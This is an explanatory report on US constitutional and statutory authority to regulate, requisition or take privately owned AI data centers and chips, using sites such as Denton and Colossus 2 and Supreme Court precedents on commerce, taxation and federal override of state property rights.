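# Government power over privately owned AI compute

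## What counts as frontier compute, and what does owning it mean in law?

Training an advanced AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and in the United States private firms own nearly all of them. A government can try to influence how AI develops through this hardware. It might require owners to report what they have, forbid certain uses, order a firm to serve the government before other customers, or take the machines. How far it may go depends on constitutional law, on statutes that Congress mostly wrote with factories and wars in mind, and on who owns what inside a data center. That ownership is often more complicated than the name on the building suggests.

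"Compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. "Frontier compute" means the large clusters of AI chips, with their buildings and power supply, that developers use to train and run the most capable models.

### Chips, buildings, power

The basic unit of frontier compute is the accelerator, a chip built for the calculations needed to train and run AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An advanced GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as an ordinary data-center processor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026). All of that electricity ends up as heat, so the building also needs a cooling plant, which draws more power. Fast network links connect the chips so that they can keep exchanging partial results during training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*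 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places.

Available power caps the number of chips a site can run, so the industry measures sites in megawatts. Some analysts reserve the word "hyperscale" for facilities that can draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American households use on average. The most useful public count is *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In November 2026 it ranked the New Carlisle site of Amazon and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts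 on average. The site figures are estimates of the power the computing hardware needs, without cooling. Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. The trend is clearer, with Epoch AI estimating that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

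Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, according to industry analyst Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Most of the growth comes from AI hardware, but the totals also include other projects, such as Amazon's warehouses.

None of this yields a legal definition, which a law would need. The Congressional Research Service reports that three bills before Congress set the threshold for a covered data center at 20, 50 and 100 megawatts. A 20-megawatt threshold would cover sites roughly a fiftieth the size of New Carlisle, and even the 100-megawatt threshold would cover many that have nothing to do with frontier training. Megawatts also measure only a site's capacity, so a campus running a single enormous training job can have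 the same rating as one running hundreds of small jobs for unrelated customers.

### Why governments look to hardware

Sastry, Heim and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, made the now-standard case for governing AI through compute. A model's other ingredients, data and algorithms, are easy to copy, as is the finished model, but chips are not. They list four related properties. A large cluster is detectable, because it needs a big building and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that someone can physically keep a user away from it. Its capacity is quantifiable. The supply chain is also narrow, with a single firm, ASML of the Netherlands, making the most advanced machines for printing chips.

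Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, so a regulator would have few large owners to deal with. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data do not cover every owner.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to their case. Better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, and some narrow models could be dangerous without needing much compute. Controlling hardware is also a better way to regulate who trains frontier models than who uses them, because anyone with a copy of a finished model can run it on relatively few machines, which a regulator would struggle to find.

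### Five interests in one cluster

The question of who owns a data center usually has more than one answer. A financing memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes a data center as a blend of real estate, infrastructure and technology, with the physical and electrical plant typically making up 30% to 50% of the capital cost. Different firms often own each layer. The register in the Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas* has separate columns for a facility's owner, occupant and operator.

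At one of the Texas sites, the land, the building and the chips have different owners. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) describes a former bitcoin mine in the city of Denton that now runs AI chips with the computing capacity of about 253,000 Nvidia H100s (a common yardstick), on 262 megawatts, at an estimated cost of $9.9 billion. The city owns the land and leases 78.85 acres to Core Scientific, as the American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities, reported. Core Scientific owns the building and lets the data halls to CoreWeave under a long-term colocation agreement (a contract to house someone else's machines), according to the industry directory entry Baxtel's *Core Scientific*. CoreWeave owns the chips and rents out computing time on them. Its customer is probably OpenAI, which Epoch AI marks as the "likely" user. Wang (2025), in *Summer weather delayed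 CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B*, also relays a Wall Street Journal report that CoreWeave planned to supply OpenAI from the site.

| Interest | What the holder has | At Denton |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Title to the ground, subject to a lease | City of Denton |
| Data center operator | The building, and a lease of the ground | Core Scientific |
| Chip owner or lender | Title to the accelerators, or a claim on them as security for a debt | CoreWeave |
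| Cloud customer | A contract for computing time | OpenAI (likely) |
| Developer | The model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model | OpenAI (likely) |

Four parties would therefore hold the five interests, since OpenAI would be both the cloud customer and the developer. Different companies can also hold those two roles. Reuters reported in June 2025, citing unnamed sources, that CoreWeave would sell capacity to Google, which would resell it to OpenAI (*CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI*, The Star, 2025). If a site like Denton used that arrangement, each of the five interests would belong to a different party, one of them a city government.

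Chip ownership can be less clear than it looks in the table. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the AI business that SpaceX acquired) as owner of the chips at the Memphis site. But Sriram reported for Reuters in May 2026 that SpaceX had disclosed more than $20 billion in lease obligations for AI equipment, under agreements between subsidiaries linked to xAI and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Another party may hold title to chips that a firm leases, and a lender can claim chips that a firm has borrowed against if the firm defaults. Anyone proposing to take xAI's chips would first have to read the financing documents to find out who has rights to them.

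The customer's position is simpler and weaker. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 2 and its older sister site, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic gets access to the chips but doesn't own them. This is normal for the leading independent developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns more than a small part of the compute it uses, according to Epoch AI. An order addressed to OpenAI alone would therefore reach some contracts and some model weights, but to reach the hardware, the government would have to address Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave. An order to seize the building at Memphis would affect Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor, which both use the site, as well as SpaceXAI. It would not necessarily give the government any developer's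 model, since a developer can keep copies of its weights elsewhere.

### Property as a bundle of rights

Lawyers deal with arrangements like Denton's by treating property as a bundle of rights over a thing, rather than as the thing itself. These usually include the rights to possess the thing, use it, exclude others from it, and sell it or give it away. The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in *United States v. General Motors* (1945), after the government took over part of a leased warehouse for wartime use. General Motors was only the tenant, but it still had a right that the government had to pay for.

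An owner can transfer some rights in a property and keep others. The city of Denton has kept title to its land but given up possession for the length of a lease. CoreWeave can sell its GPUs, but it has promised their use to someone else. Depending on its terms, a colocation agreement may give the chip owner a true lease, and with it an interest in the real estate, or only a contractual permission to keep machines there.

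In the United States, these rights come mostly from state law. Texas law determines what the lease at Denton conveys, and state commercial codes govern sales of chips and lenders' claims on them. State and local authorities also handle most land-use and construction permits for data centers. Model weights are a partial exception. Trade secret law, which probably protects them best, is both state and federal, and copyright law, if it applies to weights at all, is federal.

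Federal law can limit property rights that state law creates. Under state law, a company in Texas may own its accelerators outright and be free to sell them to anyone, but federal export rules forbid it to ship the most advanced ones to certain countries without a licence. The export rules restrict the company's right to sell but leave its other ownership rights intact.

### From reporting to ownership

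Government measures differ in how much of the bundle they remove. From the lightest to the heaviest:

1. Reporting. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies with a potential large-scale computing cluster to tell the federal government where it was and how much computing power it had. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A reporting duty leaves the owner's use of the hardware alone.
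2. Conditions on use. The owner carries on, but on terms. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "know your customer" rule, under which a cloud company must check who its clients are and report very large jobs.
3. A ban on a use. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, the bill with the 20-megawatt line, would pause construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI products, jobs and the data centers themselves. A prohibition on training runs above a certain size would belong here too.
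4. Compulsory priority. The government places an order that the firm must accept and fill before its other business. Under the Defense Production Act, a statute of 1950, this is a rated order. The firm keeps its plant and the government pays for what it buys, but the firm no longer chooses whom to serve first.
5. Temporary requisition. The government takes over the use of the cluster for a period and then hands it back. While that lasts, the owner cannot use the machines or keep the government out.
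6. Permanent ownership. The government acquires the hardware, or the company that owns it. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a public fund, with voting rights and board seats, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. Under such a law the company would go on owning its chips, while its shareholders would own less of the company. The $8.9 billion federal stake in the chipmaker Intel is a different sort of thing, because the government invested in Intel by agreement.

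The ranking is based on the degree of legal intrusion, not the cost to the owner. A two-year ban on large training runs could cost an owner far more than a two-week requisition, but the owner could more easily claim compensation for the requisition because the government would have physically taken over the machines.

Regulation sets rules for how owners may use their property but leaves them in possession. Under requisition, the government compels owners to hand over their property or its use, usually for payment. A taking is government action that counts as acquiring private property under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation", so the government may take property for public use but must pay for it. Courts usually set just compensation at the property's fair market value when the government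 took it. A regulation can also become a taking if it burdens the owner heavily enough, though the tests for this leave a lot of room for argument.

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. For instance, if Congress set national rules for where AI data centers may be located, those rules could override a county's zoning. Preemption determines which government's rule applies, but not whether an owner harmed by the federal rule should be compensated.

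Every dispute over compute raises two separate questions, whether the government may act and whether it must pay. If the government lacks authority, the owner can ask a court to block the order, and an offer of payment does not make the order lawful. If the government has authority, the order stands, but the owner may still have a claim for compensation afterwards. A lender with a claim on the chips might be satisfied with compensation, while a developer halfway through a training run would want the order stopped.

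## Does the US Congress have the power to regulate compute?

Congress very probably has the power to regulate any cluster big enough to train a frontier model, although no court has yet ruled on data centers specifically. The doubt arises because Congress can legislate only under its enumerated powers, meaning those the Constitution lists, and courts strike down statutes that fall outside them. States, by contrast, have a general "police power" to pass laws that protect health or safety. For compute, the main candidate is the power over interstate commerce, though the powers to tax, to spend and to wage war could each support some measures. A law within one of these powers could still fail on other grounds, such as free speech.

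### The commerce power

The Commerce Clause, in Article I of the Constitution, lets Congress "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States". In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court identified three categories that Congress may regulate under this power, which the Congressional Research Service's *Crime, the Commerce Clause, and the Internet* (2025) explains with examples. The first is the channels of interstate commerce, which are routes such as highways and telecommunications networks. The second is the instrumentalities, which are the means of carrying on commerce, such as trucks and phones, and courts also include people and goods in transit here. The third is activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, even if they stay within one state.

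An ordinary cloud data center fits the first two categories fairly well. Federal courts treat the internet as both a channel and an instrumentality, and internet-connected computers as instrumentalities. On September 3, 2026, the Congressional Research Service applied this reasoning to data centers. According to a summary by the website Legis1, the agency's analysts reasoned that Congress could directly regulate the design, siting, construction and operation of data centers because they perform vital functions in the network of computers that makes up the internet. The analysts also noted that no court has decided whether data centers fall within any of the categories.

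That gap matters somewhat because many of the internet rulings come from criminal cases in which a defendant sent something online, such as a threat or a fraudulent message. A rule about where a company may build is less directly connected to the traffic that passes through the building. The government would do better to defend such a rule under the third category, where four Supreme Court cases establish most of the law.

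*Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) concerned an Ohio farmer who grew more wheat than his federal quota allowed and said the extra was for use on his own farm. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because growing his own wheat meant he had to buy less, and if many farmers did the same, the national price would change. Courts have since judged a local economic activity by the combined effect of everyone who does it, a method known as aggregation.

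In *Lopez* the Court held that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not let it ban guns near schools. Government lawyers had argued that guns lead to crime, that crime raises insurance costs and disrupts education, and that poor education makes the country less productive. The Court replied that possessing a gun near a school is not an economic activity, and that the government's reasoning would let Congress regulate anything. Congress then passed the ban again with an added requirement that the gun had moved in, or otherwise affected, interstate commerce, and federal appeals courts have upheld that version.

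In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court moved back towards *Wickard*. Two Californians used home-grown marijuana for medical reasons, as state law allowed, and the Court held that Congress could still forbid it. It reasoned that some home-grown marijuana would enter the national market, so an exception would undercut the federal ban.

Finally, in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices agreed that the Commerce Clause did not allow Congress to make people buy health insurance, because there must be commerce before Congress can regulate it. By the same reasoning, Congress could not use this clause to order a company with no data centers to build one. A reporting duty or size limit for CoreWeave, which owns the chips at the Denton site, would not raise this problem, because CoreWeave already sells computing time.

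### A cluster that sells nothing

The hardest owner for Congress to regulate is one who stays out of the market. Suppose a privately funded laboratory in Texas trains a model on its own chips, uses the model only for its own research, and sells neither the model nor computing time. It keeps the cluster off the internet and generates its own power. Even a grid connection might not strengthen the government's case much. Most of the Texas grid does not exchange electricity with neighboring states, so the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power, has no authority there under current law (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*).

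Congress could base regulation on the chips' movement in commerce, since nearly every accelerator has crossed a state or national border. The federal carjacking statute applies only to vehicles that someone has "transported, shipped, or received in interstate or foreign commerce", and the Congressional Research Service reports that several courts accept proof that the car was made in another state. A statute on accelerators could use the same words. The laboratory would object that the chips stopped moving in commerce when it installed them, and that a power over anything that ever crossed a border would cover nearly every object in the country. Lower courts have mostly tolerated that breadth, but the Supreme Court has never squarely held that the Constitution allows it.

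*Wickard* is the better ground. A laboratory that trains on its own chips does not rent capacity from a cloud company, and it competes with everyone else for scarce chips and turbines. The Court had to combine Filburn's small surplus with that of other farmers to find a significant effect on the market, but a cluster on the scale of Denton, at nearly $10 billion, could affect national markets by itself. *Raich* also supports regulation, because a thief or a disgruntled employee can copy model weights and put them on the market even if the laboratory never did.

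In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court listed four considerations for such cases: whether the activity is commercial, whether the statute requires a link to interstate commerce in each case, whether Congress made findings about the economic effect, and how long the chain is from the activity to that effect. The laboratory's best argument is that its activity isn't commercial because it sells nothing, though the patients in *Raich* sold nothing either. Congress can address the second and third points when it drafts the law.

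The length of the causal chain from compute to interstate commerce depends on the reasons Congress gives for regulating. Large training runs directly increase demand for chips and electricity. If Congress said instead that a model might help someone carry out an attack, which might then damage the economy, the argument would start to resemble the one that failed in *Lopez*. The law might still be upheld, because the Court lets Congress regulate economic activity for noneconomic reasons. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* (1964), it upheld the ban on racial discrimination in hotels under the Commerce Clause, though Congress's main purpose was plainly moral. A careful drafter would still put findings about the chip and electricity markets in the statute, even if most members voted for it because they feared the models.

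A federal limit with a high threshold and findings of this kind would probably survive even the laboratory's challenge. A rule that covered a hobbyist with a handful of GPUs would be easier to challenge in court, especially if it didn't close a gap in a wider federal scheme.

### Taxing and spending

The taxing power can support a measure that the commerce power cannot. In *NFIB*, the insurance requirement survived because a different five-justice majority upheld the charge for going without insurance as a tax.

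The form of the tax matters, though, because the Constitution requires Congress to apportion "direct" taxes among the states by population. The Court has treated taxes on land and personal property as direct. A state with a tenth of the population would have to supply a tenth of the revenue, however many data centers it had. This would make little sense for compute, since Lawson and colleagues cite figures showing that 15 states accounted for 80% of data centers' electricity use in 2024. A flat annual charge on each GPU a company owns might well be struck down because it could count as a direct tax that isn't apportioned. An excise, which is a tax on an activity or transaction, only has to follow the same rules nationwide.

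The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, which Senator Ron Wyden's staff released for comment in August 2026, would impose an excise tax on data center operators of a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts. New data centers would also lose some existing tax breaks, including the immediate write-off of equipment costs. All but the largest operators would get a discount in proportion to the share of their assets that dates from before 2024, so a site with $1 million of 2023 equipment and $4 million of 2025 equipment would pay 20% less. The staff planned to release draft legislative text in the fall.

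Companies that train models on their own hardware have no receipts from doing so, which would leave a large gap in the tax. The staff would assign them "deemed" receipts, calculated from part of the cost of their buildings and equipment, their yearly expenses and a profit margin, and tax the higher of the real and deemed figures. The paper suggests applying this to operators with more than $25 billion in data center assets, and to sites that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data center services. An owner could argue that a tax calculated from the cost of its chips is really a property tax. The government has a decent answer in *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), in which the Court accepted a tax on doing business as a corporation even though Congress measured it partly by income from property.

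A more practical difficulty is deciding whom to bill. The staff define the operator as the party that both runs the facility and can sell its services, but at Denton, Core Scientific runs the building and CoreWeave sells the computing time.

The Constitution also limits Congress's use of taxes as punishment. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Court struck down a 10% tax on the annual profits of firms that knowingly employed children, because the tax was a penalty. The staff's low rate is far from a penalty. A ruinous charge on training runs above a certain size might be one, and Congress would then have to defend it under the Commerce Clause.

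Under its spending power, Congress can offer money on conditions. Legis1 describes one proposal under which state regulators, to receive certain Department of Energy grants, would have to certify that households and small businesses were not paying for data centers' power. Congress must state such conditions clearly, relate them to the purpose of the money, and leave states a real choice. In *NFIB* the Court found that states had no real choice about expanding Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, because those that declined stood to lose all their existing Medicaid funds. Energy grants are far smaller, so a state could refuse them, which also makes the condition less effective. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* points out that Congress has "plenary authority" over federal land, so it can set stricter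 terms for companies that want to build there. That authority does not cover a site like Denton, where the city owns the land.

### The war powers

The Constitution also lets Congress declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy, and pass laws "necessary and proper" to carry out these powers. The Supreme Court has read these powers broadly. In *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919), it upheld a wartime ban on liquor sales that became law ten days after the armistice. In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), it upheld rent control passed two years after the fighting ended, because the war had caused the housing shortage. Congress does not have to declare war first. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court confirmed that the power to raise armies lets Congress require universities to give military recruiters access to their campuses.

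The war power would give good support to a law that reserved part of the largest clusters for military work or required owners to guard model weights against foreign theft, but not to one meant to lower electricity bills. The justices in *Woods* worried that the war power could absorb Congress's other powers, because the economic effects of a war can last so long. In *Kentucky Distilleries*, the Court said that the Fifth Amendment still applies, so a war purpose does not settle whether the government must pay owners.

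### Bills before Congress

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced well over a dozen bills on data centers and electricity. The table, which draws mainly on Lawson and colleagues, lists the bills that bear most directly on federal authority, along with the Wyden proposal. Bills not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

| Measure | What it would do | Likely power | Status |
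|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Halt construction of AI data centers above 20 megawatts until Congress passes other AI laws | Commerce | Introduced |
| S. 1475, H.R. 6179 | Collect data on electricity use, set emissions standards for it and charge fees | Commerce or taxing | Introduced |
| H.R. 6983 | Make data centers generate their own electricity, part of it clean | Commerce | Introduced |
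| S. 5199, S. 4806 | Confirm FERC's authority over connecting large users to the grid | Commerce | Introduced |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340; related bill S. 5028) | Make state regulators consider charging data centers for grid upgrades | Commerce | House bill very likely passed by the House |
| Wyden excise tax | Tax data center operators' gross receipts | Taxing | Staff paper |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored the moratorium, which would be the most drastic of these measures. The constitutional question is not difficult, since building data centers is a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The obstacle is political. When a reporter asked Senator Josh Hawley in May whether Congress had any momentum on data centers, he answered "Only with voters" (East Idaho News, *Data center battles started in the states. Now it's Congress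 under siege*, 2026). *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that in July Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, threatened a nationwide moratorium if his party won back the House.

The Ratepayer Protection Act is much milder and has moved much faster. It cleared the House Energy and Commerce Committee 52 to 0 in July, according to the committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reports that by September 18 the House had "overwhelmingly passed" a bill that fits the Act's description, but does not name the bill.

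### When federal and state rules collide

Some states have acted on data centers without waiting for Congress. In July 2026, New York paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year. In August, the governor of Texas ordered a pause until officials had audited every project seeking a grid connection. West Virginia, by contrast, has forbidden its counties and towns to limit data centers "in any way" (The Regulatory Review, *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, 2026).

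Preemption of such state rules would rest on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution and takes three forms. In express preemption, a clause in the federal statute specifies which state laws the statute displaces. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year bar on state and local AI regulation, including language that probably applied only to AI data centers, according to the advocacy group Center for American Progress Action. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar.

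Conflict preemption requires no such clause. It applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. In May 2026 the Department of Energy authorized PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, to direct data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort to prevent blackouts. A state rule that forbade running them in such an emergency would clearly conflict with that authorization. The answer would be less clear if Congress created a federal permit for AI data centers and New York still refused to issue its own. A court would have to decide whether Congress meant the federal permit as a right to build or as one more requirement.

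Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate. The field can be narrow, as it is for nuclear power. Federal law governs the safety of reactors, but in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) the Supreme Court let California halt new nuclear plants for economic reasons, because Congress had left economic questions to the states. A federal licensing system for the safety of AI training might likewise leave a state free to pause data centers over the cost of power.

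Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may not require state legislatures to pass laws or state officials to carry out federal ones. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a federal law that required sheriffs to run background checks on gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it extended the rule to a federal law that forbade states to legalize sports betting, and explained that preemption has to work through a federal law governing private parties. A federal law that only forbade states to regulate AI, without setting a federal rule for private parties or giving them a right, would be open to challenge on that basis. Federal officials would also have to enforce any national moratorium, since Congress could not order county building departments to refuse permits.

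The Ratepayer Protection Act falls just within the limits on Congress's power. State regulators would have to consider a standard under which data centers with a demand of 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need, but they could reject it. Representative Gabe Evans, a supporter, said the bill "does not impose a federal mandate", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. The duty to consider the standard is technically a mandate, but the Supreme Court allowed that kind of duty in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982).

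The rule protects states and cities much less as owners than as governments. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld a federal law that limited the sale of drivers' personal data by both state agencies and private resellers. The city of Denton, as the data center's landlord, would therefore have to follow a federal rule that applied to every landlord of a large cluster.

### The federalism objection

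The case against a broad federal power begins with the states' long-standing control over land use and retail electricity rates. If Congress could regulate a building because it uses power, contains imported parts and connects to the internet, it could regulate every office and most homes, and *Lopez* requires a limit. The harms and benefits of a data center also fall largely on its neighbors, who disagree about them. Local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of projects in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review, while other places compete for the tax revenue. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia told East Idaho News, "Some communities may have too many, but some would like the opportunity". A single national rule would overrule one group or the other and end the states' experiments before anyone knew which had worked. Whether federal authority over data centers is unlimited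 remains untested, according to analysts quoted in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It’s not that simple* (Davidson, 2026).

Congress's power to regulate compute probably isn't unlimited, but it doesn't have to be to support a law that covers only clusters above 100 megawatts, which is far more than any home or ordinary office uses. The Supreme Court also rejected a very similar argument about land use in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), when it upheld federal rules on how coal companies mine and restore private land. The Court observed that national standards stop states from undercutting one another to attract business, and data center developers can choose among states more easily than coal companies can. The arguments for local control are good reasons for Congress to leave the states some room, but they don't show that it lacks the power to regulate. The Clean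 Air Act, for example, sets a federal minimum and lets states go further.

The objection is stronger against vague statutes. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court refused to apply a federal chemical weapons law to a woman who had tried to poison her husband's lover, because Congress had not clearly said that the law covered such a local crime. An agency that tried to control data center siting under a general phrase in an old energy or communications statute could lose for the same reason, even though Congress could have explicitly given it that authority.

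## How has federal law overridden property rights created by the states?

For two centuries, owners have invoked state-law property rights against federal rules. They have seldom stopped a rule from applying. Their claims for compensation have had more mixed results, depending largely on what property the state had given them, such as a riverbed, a share of a stream's flow or the airspace above a farm.

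### Rivers and a marina

The first major conflict was over a monopoly New York had granted Robert Livingston and Robert Fulton on running steamboats in the state's waters. Aaron Ogden, who later acquired a share of the monopoly, sued a competitor, Thomas Gibbons, in New York's Court of Chancery, according to Teaching American History's *Gibbons v. Ogden*. Gibbons argued that his license under the federal Coasting Act of 1793 let him navigate the waters of any state, according to Annenberg Classroom. He lost in New York but won 6–0 in the Supreme Court in 1824.

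The National Archives' *Gibbons v. Ogden (1824)* abridges Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion. Marshall reasoned that commerce includes navigation and that Congress's power over interstate commerce continues inside a state's borders. He left open whether a state may regulate such commerce when Congress has not. Because Congress had acted in this case, New York's law had to yield to the federal one, regardless of which state power New York had used to pass it. Ogden could no longer keep federally licensed steamboats out of New York's waters. The case did not involve compensation.

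In *United States v. Chandler-Dunbar Water Power Co.* (1913), a company that owned a strip of riverbank sought compensation from the federal government. The strip lay at the rapids of the St. Marys River, between Lake Superior and the lower Great Lakes. Michigan law also gave the company the riverbed as far as the Canadian border. About two-thirds of the river ran over that bed, and the company sold power from it, using dams that the Secretary of War had allowed under revocable permits. In 1909 Congress declared the whole American side of the river necessary for navigation, revoked the permits and ordered the government to acquire the bank by compulsory purchase. The trial court awarded the company $652,332, including $550,000 for the water power. The company wanted $3,450,000 for the power alone.

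The U.S. Supreme Court struck out the $550,000. It accepted that state law decides who owns a riverbed, but held that such ownership had always been subject to Congress's control of navigation. It also held that Congress, not judges, should decide whether the river carried more water than ships needed. The company still got paid for the land on the bank. The company also objected that the 1909 act let the Secretary of War lease out surplus water power, so the government could sell what the company had lost. The Court answered that the company had never owned the river and so had no say in how the surplus was used.

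Lawyers call this federal right the navigation servitude. A servitude is a right over someone else's property. This one lets the federal government use navigable waters for navigation without paying people whose water-dependent property loses value. It covers the stream and its bed up to the ordinary high-water mark. The government has to pay for land it takes above that line, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Rands* (1967) shows how little the payment might include.

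The Rands family owned land on the Columbia River and had leased it to the state of Oregon, with an option to buy. Part of it was apparently to become a port. Oregon never used the option, and the federal government took the land for a dam and lock project. The trial judge valued it for sand, gravel and farming, at about a fifth of what the family claimed it was worth as a port. The Supreme Court agreed with the judge. It reasoned that a port is worth more because ships can reach it, and that the government didn't have to pay for the value added by access it can grant or withhold. Oregon law might give a riverbank owner a right of access that was good against neighbors or the state, but this right did not bind the United States. The federal government then sold the land to Oregon for considerably less than the option price.

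The law review article *Just and Unjust Compensation* calls the *Rands* principle fundamentally unfair to landowners. The criticism seems right, because anyone buying riverfront land pays for the river access. Congress softened the rule in 1970 by requiring the government to pay full market value, including any value that depends on access to the water, when it takes land above the high-water mark for a river or harbor project. An owner who keeps the land but loses the access still has no claim under that statute. Congress could also repeal the statute, because the constitutional rule in *Rands* has not changed.

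It makes little difference whether the owner's title comes from state or federal law. In *United States v. Cherokee Nation* (1987), the tribe held its riverbed under federal treaties. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the navigational servitude still applied, so the government had not taken the tribe's property when it exercised its power over navigation there.

A dispute in Hawaii showed a limit to the servitude. Kuapa Pond, a 523-acre lagoon on Oahu, was separated from a navigable bay by a barrier beach, and Hawaii law treated it as private property. A developer, Kaiser Aetna, leased the pond in 1961, dredged it, cut a channel to the bay and built a marina, and a community of about 22,000 people grew up around it. The Army Corps of Engineers, which regulates navigable waters, had advised that work in the pond needed no permit and had gone along with the plan for the channel.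 In 1972 a dispute arose, and the government argued that the pond had become navigable water, so Kaiser Aetna needed permission for further work and had to let the public in.

In *Kaiser Aetna v. United States* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could regulate the marina and even open it to the public, but that opening it would be a taking requiring compensation. The six-justice majority gave weight to the pond's private status under Hawaii law, the money spent on it and the owner's right to exclude others, which the Court considered one of the most important property rights. The Corps could have refused to allow the channel in order to protect navigation in the bay, or attached conditions to it. Once it had let the developer build, however, the government had to pay for public access.

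Justice Harry Blackmun and two colleagues dissented. They thought the pond had always been navigable because the tide flowed in and out of it, and that the servitude should cover all navigable waters, including those improved with private money. Federal regulation and public access would then have had the same boundary, which developers could have planned around. But the government could also have opened a private marina to everyone without paying for it, and the majority was unwilling to extend a rule about natural waterways that far.

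### Dams and the water behind them

The federal government regulates hydroelectric power on rivers as well as navigation. Since 1920, anyone who wants to build a hydroelectric dam on navigable water has needed a license from the Federal Power Commission, now FERC. The states kept their own water laws, which led to disputes over who decides whether and how a dam operates, and over what happens to private rights in the water.

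The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Iowa Hydro-Electric Cooperative v. Federal Power Commission* (1946) settled much of the first. The cooperative planned a $14.6 million project to divert nearly all of the Cedar River through an eight-mile canal to a power plant on the Mississippi. The diversion would have raised the plant's capacity from 15,000 to 50,000 kilowatts. Iowa required a state permit for any dam, and its law required diverted water to return to the stream at the nearest practicable place, which alone would have ruled out the canal. The commission dismissed the application because the cooperative had not shown that it met Iowa's requirements.

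The Supreme Court reversed this. It reasoned that requiring a state permit would give Iowa a veto over a federal project, and that requiring the cooperative to meet the state's conditions without the permit would be almost as bad, because the state and federal rules conflicted. The ruling hurt Iowa, since the commission could now consider a project that state officials opposed, but it did not affect the property of people along the river. The cooperative had already obtained options on 98% of the riparian rights (the water rights that come with owning land along a river) on the stretch of the Cedar that would lose most of its flow. Section 27 of the Federal Power Act also preserves state laws on water used for irrigation or for municipal "or other uses", along with any vested rights under them. The Court read this as protecting mainly property rights in water, not a state's power to regulate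 dams.

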